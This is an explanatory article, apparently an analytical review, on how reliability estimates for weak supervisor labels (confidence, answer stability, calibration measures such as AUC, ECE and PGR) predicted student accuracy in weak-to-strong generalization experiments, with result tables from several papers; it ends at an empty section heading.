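# Which label-reliability estimates predicted correctness in weak-to-strong experiments

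## What does a weak-to-strong experiment measure, and what would count as a good reliability estimate?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the problem of training a model when the only teacher is less capable than the model itself. AI safety researchers care about it because developers train today's language models using human judgments of their answers, and those judgments become less reliable as the answers get harder to check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to study the problem before models surpass their human judges. A small language model labels the training data in place of the human, and a much larger model learns from those labels.

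Many of the labels are wrong. If the larger model trains on all of them (naive training), it usually ends up better than its teacher but worse than it would have been with true labels. One remedy is to identify the wrong labels and drop them or give them less weight. In the situation the experiment imitates, nobody has the true answers, so researchers need a reliability estimate, which is a score, computed without them, for how likely a label is to be correct.

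### The three steps and the three settings

Researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, meaning they train it further on a particular task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels examples outside its training data, and its answers are the weak labels. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels. They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels. The accuracy of that copy, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task with perfect supervision. The researchers have true labels for the student's examples but withhold them from the student.

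The larger model may outperform its weak supervisor because it has already learned much of the relevant ability in pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. But if it fitted the weak labels perfectly, it would reproduce every mistake in them and have exactly the supervisor's accuracy.

Burns and colleagues ran the design on models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, in three settings:

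- Language tasks. They took 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and turned each into a yes-or-no task. A multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, each either right or wrong. The classes were about equal in size, so guessing scored 50%.
- Chess puzzles from the website lichess.org. The model reads the moves that led to a position and has to give the first move of the solution. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the student on another 50,000.
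- Preference comparisons from the data behind ChatGPT. A person had compared two replies to the same dialogue, and the model predicts which one the person preferred. The "true" label here is a human preference, which is a looser standard than the best move in a chess position.

The weak labels for the language tasks and preference comparisons are probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that an answer is right. For chess, the label is only the move the supervisor rates most likely, and it doesn't show how close the second choice came. A probabilistic label already includes a reliability estimate, because a target of 0.55 moves a student whose prediction is near 0.5 far less than a target of 0.98 does. Filtering these labels by confidence therefore partly repeats information the student already has. The chess labels lack that information, so anyone who wants to filter them by confidence has to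 get it from the supervisor.

### Performance gap recovered, and recovery

To express how far the student gets, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A student as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

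Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, start the count somewhere else, at the accuracy the student had before any training on the task:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (strong ceiling − untrained student)

If the student in the example scored 68% before training, it gained 4 of a possible 12 points, so recovery is 33%. The other measure gives 60% for the same run.

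PGR and recovery can differ even more in real runs. In one multiple-choice experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% untrained, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on true ones. Its PGR was therefore 83%, but its recovery was only 12%. Most of the PGR came from the student's lead over its supervisor before training. On their chess puzzles, recovery was higher than PGR because untrained models scored zero. A student that reached 37.0%, with a supervisor at 28.5% and a ceiling of 52.9%, had a recovery of 70% and a PGR of 35%. As long as the student stays below the ceiling, the measure with the lower starting point gives the higher percentage.

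*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds an "outperforming ratio" to measure whether the weak supervisor was worth having, which neither starting point shows. The ratio compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the limited supply of true labels. If the directly trained model has the smaller error, the weak supervisor was not worth having.

PGR also becomes unstable when the supervisor and ceiling accuracies are close together. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 50 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 89% is about one point, and the supervisor and ceiling accuracies have errors of their own. PGR is meaningless if the ceiling is below the supervisor. With a supervisor at 90% and a ceiling at 88%, a student at 89% gets a PGR of 50% despite doing worse than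 its supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

Researchers have worked around this in several ways. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which applies a version of PGR to a related problem, describes the values as noisy and heavy-tailed, and averages the performances before taking a single ratio. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a pair of models with a substantial gap between them, which is probably the simplest fix. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR but finds no meaningful insight in how it varied across weak models.

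Percentages are even harder to compare across papers, because the measures, datasets and models behind them differ. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, but computed PGR from a ranking measure instead of accuracy and left out four datasets on which every model was almost perfect. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) uses several supervisors and averages the PGR over them. With a student at 80%, a ceiling of 90% and supervisors at 60% and 75%, that average is 50%, although the student closed 67% of one gap and 33% of the other. Ceilings differ as well. On multiple-choice tasks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the ceiling model on at most 2,000 true labels, and more labels might have raised the ceiling. A PGR or recovery figure is informative when compared with another from the same paper that has the same supervisor, student,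 ceiling and test. For other comparisons, the raw accuracies are safer.

### Scoring the estimate itself

Researchers have estimated label reliability from five sources. The first is the supervisor's confidence, which is either the probability it gives its own answer or the certainty it states when asked. The second is the stability of its answers, which researchers measure by repeating or rewording a question and counting how often the answer stays the same. The third is agreement among supervisors: several models label the same example, and researchers consider a label more reliable when the models agree. The fourth is the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can train a small second network on these activations to predict whether the label is correct, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this a neural trust function. The fifth is the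 student's own confidence. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer.

Whatever its source, the score can be used to filter or reweight the labels. Filtering keeps only the labels with the best scores. Reweighting keeps all the labels but gives those with better scores more weight in training.

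Four measures describe how well a score tracks correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the first three, and the fourth belongs to filtering:

- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Of the labels that score about 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To compute it, sort the labels into bins by score, take the difference between the average score and the share correct in each bin, ignore the sign, and average over the bins, weighting each by the number of labels in it.
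- The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
- Purity is the share of correct labels among those that a filter keeps.

In a hypothetical set of five weak labels with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the labels at 0.7 and 0.3 are wrong. The correct label scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong label, so AUC is 0.83. The calibration error can be computed by splitting the scores into two bins at 0.5. The upper bin has an average score of 0.75 and three of its four labels are correct, so its error is zero. The lower bin holds one wrong label with a score of 0.3, so the total calibration error is 0.3 × 1/5 = 0.06. The Brier score is 0.16. Keeping only the top two labels gives a purity of 100%, and keeping the top three gives 67%.

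Of two other estimates for the same labels, one gives every label a score of 0.6 and the other halves the original scores.

| Estimate | AUC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score | Purity of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 100% |
| 0.6 for every label | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 60% on average |
| Original scores, halved | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 100% |

The constant estimate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one label from another. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports AUC and the Brier score alongside calibration error. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, but that doesn't show how well confidence separated correct labels from incorrect ones.

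The halved scores have the opposite fault. They are badly off as probabilities, with a worse Brier score than the constant, but they select exactly the same labels as the originals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC less useful than calibration for deployed systems. That seems right for someone who has to act on a stated confidence, but only the order matters for a filter that keeps a fixed number of labels. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUC for a similar reason, since models often misjudge the scale of their stated confidence. Calibration matters when a method uses the scores' actual values, as in reweighting or a rule such as "keep everything above 0.9".

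Calibration error and purity need careful interpretation. Calibration error depends on the choice of bins, so giving each of the five labels its own bin raises the original estimate from 0.06 to 0.34. Purity depends on how many labels were correct before filtering and how many the filter keeps. For example, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84 in two mathematics experiments, but purities of 69% and 95%.

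### Why a good ranking may not help the student

All four measures can be computed before training a student, by comparing the scores with the withheld true labels. Testing whether the estimate helps is a separate step that requires training one student with the filter or weights and another without, then comparing their accuracy on true test labels.

An estimate can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose 80% of 10,000 weak labels are correct, and a filter keeps 2,000 labels, of which 98% are correct. The filter is excellent at detecting correct labels, but it discards 6,040 correct labels along with 1,960 wrong ones, or about three correct labels for every wrong one.

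The labels that filtering discards are unlikely to be a random sample. A weak supervisor tends to be sure of easy questions, which the student may have been able to answer before training. In the mathematics experiments of *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer hard questions and a narrower range of topics. Past a certain point, stricter filtering made the student worse.

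The kind of error that remains after filtering also matters. Students trained naively already override some wrong labels, which is how they outperform their supervisors. In synthetic experiments, Burns and colleagues found that the student's performance depended on the structure of the supervisor's errors as well as their number, and that errors the student could easily imitate did more harm. A filter might remove scattered errors that the student would have ignored and keep confident, systematic ones that it would learn, so that label purity rises but the student's accuracy barely changes.

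### Three controls

Conversely, a filter may help the student for reasons unrelated to label correctness. For instance, easy examples might be better training material for a particular student. Separating these explanations requires three controls.

The first control is equal training size. If one student trains on 2,000 filtered labels and another on 10,000 unfiltered ones, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of label quality from that of quantity. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave competing methods the same number of examples, 50,000 for chess. This control only tests whether the chosen examples are better than the same number picked at random. Someone who has all the examples also wants to know whether training on the filtered ones beats training on the whole pool.

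Matching on difficulty tests whether a filter does more than pick out easy questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues sorted chess puzzles into bins by lichess rating, which reflects how human players fare on them, and drew random puzzles from the bins in the same proportions as the filtered set. By this measure, the comparison set is as easy as the filtered one, but its labels are about as accurate as the supervisor's usually are. Any remaining advantage for the filter must come from something other than rated difficulty, though a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model. To prevent a related shortcut in the test itself, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty in their coding data, so that a model could not predict the label from difficulty alone.

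The last control keeps the filtered inputs but replaces their labels with true ones. Any resulting improvement in the student is the performance lost to wrong labels that passed the filter. Comparing this student with one trained on an equal number of random examples, also with true labels, isolates the effect of the choice of inputs. Burns and colleagues used the same logic to study difficulty by itself. They graded each language example by the smallest model that could reliably get it right, then trained students on equal-sized sets with true labels that differed only in how hard the examples were allowed to be.

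## When did keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels help?

Using the supervisor's own probability as a reliability estimate takes no extra computation, because the supervisor already computes it when it produces a label. Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were about 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same in the language tasks and in chess.

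The evidence for this is thin. It is one paragraph in an appendix of preliminary experiments, with no student accuracies, and Burns and colleagues warn that they did not tune the methods optimally. A looser cutoff than 20% might have continued to help as label quality rose. The result is still a little surprising, because the supervisors were typically well calibrated and yet the filter failed on labels of quite ordinary quality.

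### Why good calibration was not enough

If a supervisor is well calibrated, the fraction of labels above a confidence cutoff that are correct equals their average confidence. Its confidence scores therefore predict how accurate the filtered set will be, but training on a more accurate set can still give worse results than training on the full one.

Filtering has less room to improve the labels when more of them are already correct. Suppose the supervisor labels 10,000 examples and the filter keeps 1,000. Filtering can raise the share of correct labels by at most 40 percentage points if 60% were correct to begin with, but by at most 20 if 80% were, and the student loses nine-tenths of its training data either way. Some of the wrong labels would also have done little harm, because the student would have overridden them. In the language tasks, the labels were probabilities, so the doubtful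 ones already had less influence, but this can't explain the chess result.

The examples the filter kept were probably also too easy. In Burns and colleagues' difficulty experiment, test accuracy generally rose as they added harder language examples to the training set, although large models often did well when trained on easy examples alone. The researchers did not determine which of these causes made the confidence filter fail.

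In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), the vision-language model BiomedCLIP labeled tissue images for a much smaller image classifier. This makes the experiment a test of noisy labels, not strictly of weak-to-strong training. The confidence filter raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6% but kept only about 51% of the images. For every 100 images, it removed about 19 wrong labels and 30 correct ones.

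The classifier also trained on some images with true labels, and the effect of the filter depended on how many. With 20 or fewer, filtering lowered the classifier's AUC on test images by 0.005 to 0.007. With 50 or more, filtering raised it by 0.01 to 0.03, although label purity rose by the same amount in both cases. An average over both would have hidden this difference. According to *From Theory to Decision Rule*, a classifier with very few true labels needs the extra images, even badly labelled ones, but when it has more true labels, the systematic errors in the weak ones become the larger problem.

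### A comparison with equal training sets

The equal training sets of Uzunoğlu and colleagues separate a filter's choice of labels from the loss of data. Their experiments covered three domains:

- Multiple choice. The questions came from five datasets on science and social situations. The weak label is the answer option to which the supervisor gives the highest probability.
- Chess. The supervisor reads a list of the pieces and their squares, then writes a move.
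- Mathematics. The supervisor writes out a solution. The students then train on the selected problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

For multiple choice and chess, the supervisors were the smallest models in two open families, OLMo2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). The OLMo2 supervisor labelled data for three students of up to 13 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 supervisor for five of up to 14 billion. In two of these eight pairings, the student started out as the same model as the supervisor. For mathematics, Qwen3 supervisors of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters labelled data for students of 4 and 8 billion. A separate test paired Google's Gemma3-1B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

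Pretrained models often failed to write a valid chess move, so the researchers first fine-tuned the chess supervisors on 10,000 puzzles with true labels. That training gave them an advantage over the supervisors in multiple choice and mathematics, which had no such training on the task.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. The simplest is the log-probability of the supervisor's answer divided by the answer's length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. For multiple choice, they also computed this score after adding five worked examples to the prompt. In chess and mathematics, they asked the supervisor to report its own confidence. Naive training here means training on an equal number of weak labels drawn at random.

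The training set had 50,000 puzzles in chess and 500 problems in the Llama test. In the other experiments, the researchers used the true labels to set its size. In multiple choice, each method kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. In the main mathematics experiments, they took the number of problems the supervisor had solved and reduced it to allow for the errors of their own filter, the trust function, which left between 416 and 561 of 2,749 problems. The comparison between filters is fair because the true labels decided only how many examples to keep, not which ones. Someone without true labels would have to guess the number, though, and could easily guess badly.

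In mathematics, the random baseline drew more problems from the difficulty levels on which the supervisor was more accurate, and the researchers needed true labels to identify those levels. The confidence filters were therefore compared with a stronger baseline than purely random selection.

### Multiple choice and chess

The table gives the students' test accuracy in percent. The multiple-choice figures are averages over the five datasets.

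| Supervisor → student | Multiple choice: naive | Log-probability | Log-probability, five examples | Chess: naive | Log-probability | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 39.9 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
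| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 33.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 |

In multiple choice, filtering by log-probability changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in all eight pairings, and sometimes lowered it. The Qwen3 students had little to gain, since training on an equal number of true labels beat naive training by only 0.8 to 2.7 points. The two larger OLMo2 students are more informative because they had more to gain. True labels raised their accuracy by 4.5 and 6.5 points over naive training, while the filter changed it by −0.1 and +0.4 points, respectively.

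Adding five worked examples before scoring helped in every pairing, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student had the largest average gain, about four-fifths of which came from OpenBookQA, a dataset of elementary science questions. On that dataset, the student scored 65.4% untrained, 54.2% after naive training, 55.4% after filtering by plain log-probability, and 67.2% when the five examples were added. The smallest Qwen3 student, by contrast, gained on all five datasets.

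The worked examples may have helped by showing the supervisor what kind of answer the task called for, which made its probabilities a better guide to correctness. They may also have changed the labels, since the supervisor's label is the option it scores highest and the examples were in the prompt when it scored the options. If some labels improved, part of the gain came from more accurate labels rather than better selection. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

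In chess, plain log-probability worked much better. Filtering by it raised accuracy in seven of the eight pairings, by 0.9 to 9.9 points, and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student did slightly better when trained on the filtered labels than on an equal number of true labels for randomly chosen puzzles (36.9% against 36.3%).

Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test whether the gains from confidence were statistically significant. When they tested their trust function against true labels, however, a 2.4-point difference on the chess test had a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Most of the chess gains from confidence are therefore probably too large to be due to the choice of test puzzles, but they could still vary between training runs.

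Filtering by self-reported confidence gave inconsistent results. With the OLMo2 supervisor, it improved on naive training by 0.4 to 0.7 points. With the Qwen3 supervisor, one student gained 4.8 points and the other four lost 1.9 to 4.7. In all eight supervisor-student pairings, it did worse than filtering by the same supervisor's log-probability.

### Mathematics

The main mathematics experiments tested students on problems from AIME, an American school competition. Compared with naive training, log-probability filtering changed accuracy by +1.1, −0.4, −0.5 and +0.5 points in the four pairings. Filtering by self-reported confidence lowered accuracy in all four, by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

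These results are hard to interpret because almost any training helped. Naive training raised the students' accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and using true labels raised it by only another 1.4 to 3.3. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious, so label quality might have little effect on these students' accuracy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the Llama experiment to address this worry, since Llama models are much less prone to the effect. Gemma3-1B labeled training problems from the MATH dataset, and the researchers tested the Llama model on 500 MATH problems.

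| Training of the Llama student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Naive | 43.0% |
| Filtered by log-probability | 41.3% |
| Filtered by self-reported confidence | 44.2% |
| True labels | 51.7% |

Naive training and both confidence filters left the student worse than it had been with no training. The 1.6-point difference between log-probability filtering and naive training is small for a test of 500 problems, so it doesn't justify concluding that log-probability was worse than chance. But true labels improved the student by 6 points, and the confidence filters produced none of that gain. The supervisor's labels could still be useful, because the student reached 51.1% when the trust function chose among them.

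### What the successful cases had in common

The multiple-choice results don't fit the pattern one would expect from Burns and colleagues, in which confidence filtering works when the weak labels are bad. On OpenBookQA, the OLMo2 supervisor answered 33.4% of questions correctly, where guessing among four options gives 25%. This is closer to guessing than 60% on a yes-or-no task, yet filtering by log-probability changed the accuracy of its three students by only +0.8, −0.4 and +1.2 points. The Gemma supervisor was also wrong more often than right on the MATH test, and confidence filtering did not help there either.

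The strictness of the filter may be part of the reason. If a supervisor answers a third of the questions correctly, the filter keeps a third of its labels, unless the limit of 2,000 applies. This is a much larger share than 5% to 20%, so more doubtful labels get through.

I suspect that the training of the supervisor matters more.

The chess supervisors had been fine-tuned on 10,000 puzzles with true answers, which pushes a model's probabilities towards how often its moves are right. Burns and colleagues also trained their supervisors on their tasks. The multiple-choice and mathematics supervisors had no such training, so the probability of an answer may partly reflect how common its wording is. A mathematical solution can consist almost entirely of predictable text and still contain one mistake that invalidates it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues likewise suggest that likelihood is a poorly calibrated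 guide to long chains of reasoning. The benefit from five worked examples also fits this explanation, if the examples acted as a weak substitute for training.

On this reading, confidence filtering helps when the supervisor has trained on the task but is still often wrong. Both were true of the chess supervisors in the 2026 comparison, which had accuracies of 28.5% and 6.9%. Burns and colleagues' more accurate supervisors had also trained on their tasks, but they made too few mistakes for a strict filter to help.

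This is a conjecture from a handful of cases, and chess differs from the other domains in other ways, including a far larger training set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give no AUC or purity for the confidence scores, so the multiple-choice filter may have failed to find correct labels, or may have found correct labels that taught the student nothing new. Fine-tuning the multiple-choice supervisors on some labelled questions and repeating the comparison would directly test this conjecture.

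### Discarding doubtful labels or using them later

Results are mixed for preference data, where each label marks the better of two replies. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) found that training on the most confident 30% of weak labels beat training on all of them, in single runs scored by a reward model.

An older experiment, in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), had less encouraging results. It started with 14,472 comparisons with their original labels and added weakly labelled ones above various confidence cutoffs. It measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall.

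| Confidence cutoff | Weak labels added | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130,248 | 52.1 |
| 0.985 | 15,810 | 55.4 |
| 0.990 | 4,189 | 57.6 |
| 0.995 | 956 | 57.7 |
| No weak labels | 0 | 59.5 |

Each stricter cutoff gave a better model but also added fewer weak labels, and adding none gave the best model (last row). Without a comparison between training sets of equal size, we can't tell whether the filter chose good labels or only limited the damage by choosing few. The Llama experiment also shows that a filter can beat naive training and still be worse than not training the student on weak labels.

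Confidence can also be used to set the order of training, without discarding the doubtful labels. In a study by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent a week tuning four established methods by hand, including training on confident weak labels. The best of the four reached a PGR of 23% on chat preferences. The team then had AI agents work on the same problem. One of the agents' methods trained the student for two epochs (passes through the data) on the more confident half of the labels, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 68%. Starting with the confident labels may help, and the doubtful ones may still contain useful information.

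Another of the agents' methods reached 75% and avoided the most confident labels. Its score favoured labels the supervisor gave a probability of about 0.89, on the theory that extreme confidence suggests a shortcut and low confidence suggests noise. The other three components of the score came from the strong model's internal representations, so the result can't be credited to moderate confidence alone. Both figures are probably inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring on the test set as often as they liked.

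## Did stable answers across reworded prompts or repeated samples mark correct labels?

A written solution can have a high probability because its wording is ordinary, even when its answer is wrong. Counting final answers avoids this. If a supervisor solves a problem ten times and gets 42 nine times, those nine solutions count as agreement even if they are worded differently.

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Yue Guo and Yi Yang collected repeated answers by rewording the question or reordering its answer choices. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Junhao Shi, Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and sampled several solutions with some randomness.

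These checks can disagree. A supervisor that favours whichever option comes first looks stable when given the same prompt ten times, but its answer changes when the options are reordered. A misconception learned in training can pass both checks.

Neither check needs the supervisor's probabilities or internal activations. Guo and Yang therefore suggest that their check would also work on human labellers. But people may remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

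### Guo and Yang's filter

The filter has five steps:

1. Write N versions of each question. For multiple choice, each version lists the same options in a different order. For open-ended mathematics problems, GPT-4o paraphrases the question.
2. Have the supervisor answer every version.
3. Compute the share of the N answers that each distinct answer received, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they are all different.
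5. Keep the half of the questions with the lowest entropy, and train the student on them.

In Guo and Yang's example, the supervisor answers five versions of a question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2 for "2%", 0.4 for "5%" and 0.4 for "10%", so the entropy is

H = −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 1.05 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. For comparison, four matching answers and one different one would give 0.50, and five different answers would give 1.61.

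The filter keeps or drops whole questions. If it keeps a question, the student trains on all N of its answers, each paired with the version of the question that produced it. A question whose answers split four to one could therefore pass, and the student would train on the minority answer too. The filter doesn't take a majority vote, so any improvement in label accuracy comes from the choice of questions.

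### Guo and Yang's weights

Their other method keeps every question and gives each answer a weight in the training loss:

wₖ = exp(pₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the distinct answers. T is a temperature that controls how much more weight common answers get, and Guo and Yang set it to 0.2. In the example, the exponentials are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for "2%" and e² ≈ 7.39 for each of the other two. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42.

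The loss also includes each answer as many times as it occurred, so common answers gain weight twice. "2%" appears once with a weight of 0.16, while "5%" and "10%" each appear twice, with a weight of 0.42 each time. "2%" therefore has about 8% of the question's total weight, compared with 20% if all five answers counted equally.

The formula also gives more weight to questions whose answers agree. If all five answers are the same, each has a weight of 1 and the question's total is 5. The total in the example is about 1.84, and five different answers would give a total of 1. The method is therefore a softer version of the filter that also favors the majority answer within each question.

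### Did low entropy go with correct labels?

Guo and Yang tested both methods on four datasets:

- HellaSwag, where the model picks a plausible continuation of a passage.
- MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects.
- The commonsense part of ETHICS, where the model judges whether the narrator of a story acted acceptably.
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

With Llama2-7B as the supervisor, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose on all four datasets. The weights were also higher on average for correct labels than for wrong ones.

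This shows that the estimate carried some information about correctness, but not how much. Guo and Yang plot label accuracy at each level of entropy but don't report an AUC, the purity of the half they kept, or N for the experiments. The two-choice ETHICS questions have only two possible option orders, so unless the supervisor saw the same order more than once, the entropy could only distinguish agreement from disagreement.

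The supervisor's accuracy also limits purity. Llama2-7B got 5.8% of the GSM8K test problems right. If its training labels were about as accurate, a filter that keeps half of them could reach at most 12% purity, even with a perfect ranking. On MMLU, where the supervisor scored 40.4%, the limit would be about 81%. Only HellaSwag and ETHICS, where it scored about 80%, had enough correct labels to fill the kept half.

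### Student accuracy with equal amounts of data

Llama2-7B supervised Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and Mistral-7B also supervised Llama3-8B. Most of the students were newer than their supervisors but hardly larger.

The new methods had more training examples than naive training because they used N versions of each question, while naive training used one answer per question. Guo and Yang therefore also ran each method on a random sample of its data, the same size as the naive training set. The table gives accuracies in percent for these equal-size runs.

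| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive | Filtered | Reweighted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
| | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 80.1 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 89.4 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| MMLU | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 40.4 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 48.0 | 50.9 |
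| | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 40.4 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 60.9 |
| | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 57.9 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 79.0 | 67.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 84.2 |
| | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 79.0 | 73.4 | 81.6 | 75.3 | 89.8 |
| | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 86.5 |
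| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.6 |

Filtering beat or tied naive training in 15 of the 16 cases, and reweighting beat it in 13, but the size of the gains varied widely by dataset. Filtering added an average of about 14.5 points on ETHICS, but only 1.4 on HellaSwag, 0.8 on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K. Reweighting added about 7 points on ETHICS and 2.9 on MMLU, made almost no difference on GSM8K, and slightly lowered the average on HellaSwag.

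Several of the small gains could easily be due to chance. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a gain of 0.3 points is four more problems solved. On HellaSwag, with 5,000 test questions, the standard error of the difference between two students' scores is roughly 0.7 points. Filtering raised scores by about that much in two of the four pairings.

### Most of the gain was repair

On ETHICS, all four naive students did worse than their supervisors, by 5.6 to 22.5 points. Wrong labels alone don't explain the drop. A student that copied every mistake would still have matched its supervisor's 79%, but one scored 60.5%. The students were also able to learn the task, since they reached 84% to 90% when trained on true labels. Guo and Yang do not investigate what went wrong in training on the weak labels.

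Filtering mostly undid this damage. The three students supervised by Llama2-7B finished 1.4 to 2.6 points above their supervisor, while the student supervised by Mistral-7B stayed 6.5 points below. About nine-tenths of the total gain on ETHICS therefore made up for what naive training had lost relative to the supervisor. With reweighting, all four students still scored below their supervisors.

Preventing a collapse is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a reliability estimate than improving a student that already outperforms its supervisor. Excluding ETHICS, filtering raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and half of that gain came from Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, where the naive student also scored below its supervisor.

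Prompt variety may also explain the repair. The filtered and reweighted students trained on reordered or paraphrased prompts, while the naive students saw each question in its original form. Reordering the options could by itself keep a student from learning a shortcut based on their position. The equal-size runs don't rule this out, because they match the number of training examples but not the variety of prompts. Training a student on randomly chosen reworded examples, with no filter or weights, would show whether prompt variety explains the repair, but Guo and Yang did not do this.

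However, the comparison would have disadvantaged the filter if the students needed a wide range of questions. The filter's training sets were the same size as the naive ones but contained only about half as many different questions, with each appearing about twice on average. Reweighting kept all the questions, which may be why it did better than filtering on MMLU, where variety matters more because the questions cover 57 subjects.

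### The full runs and their failures

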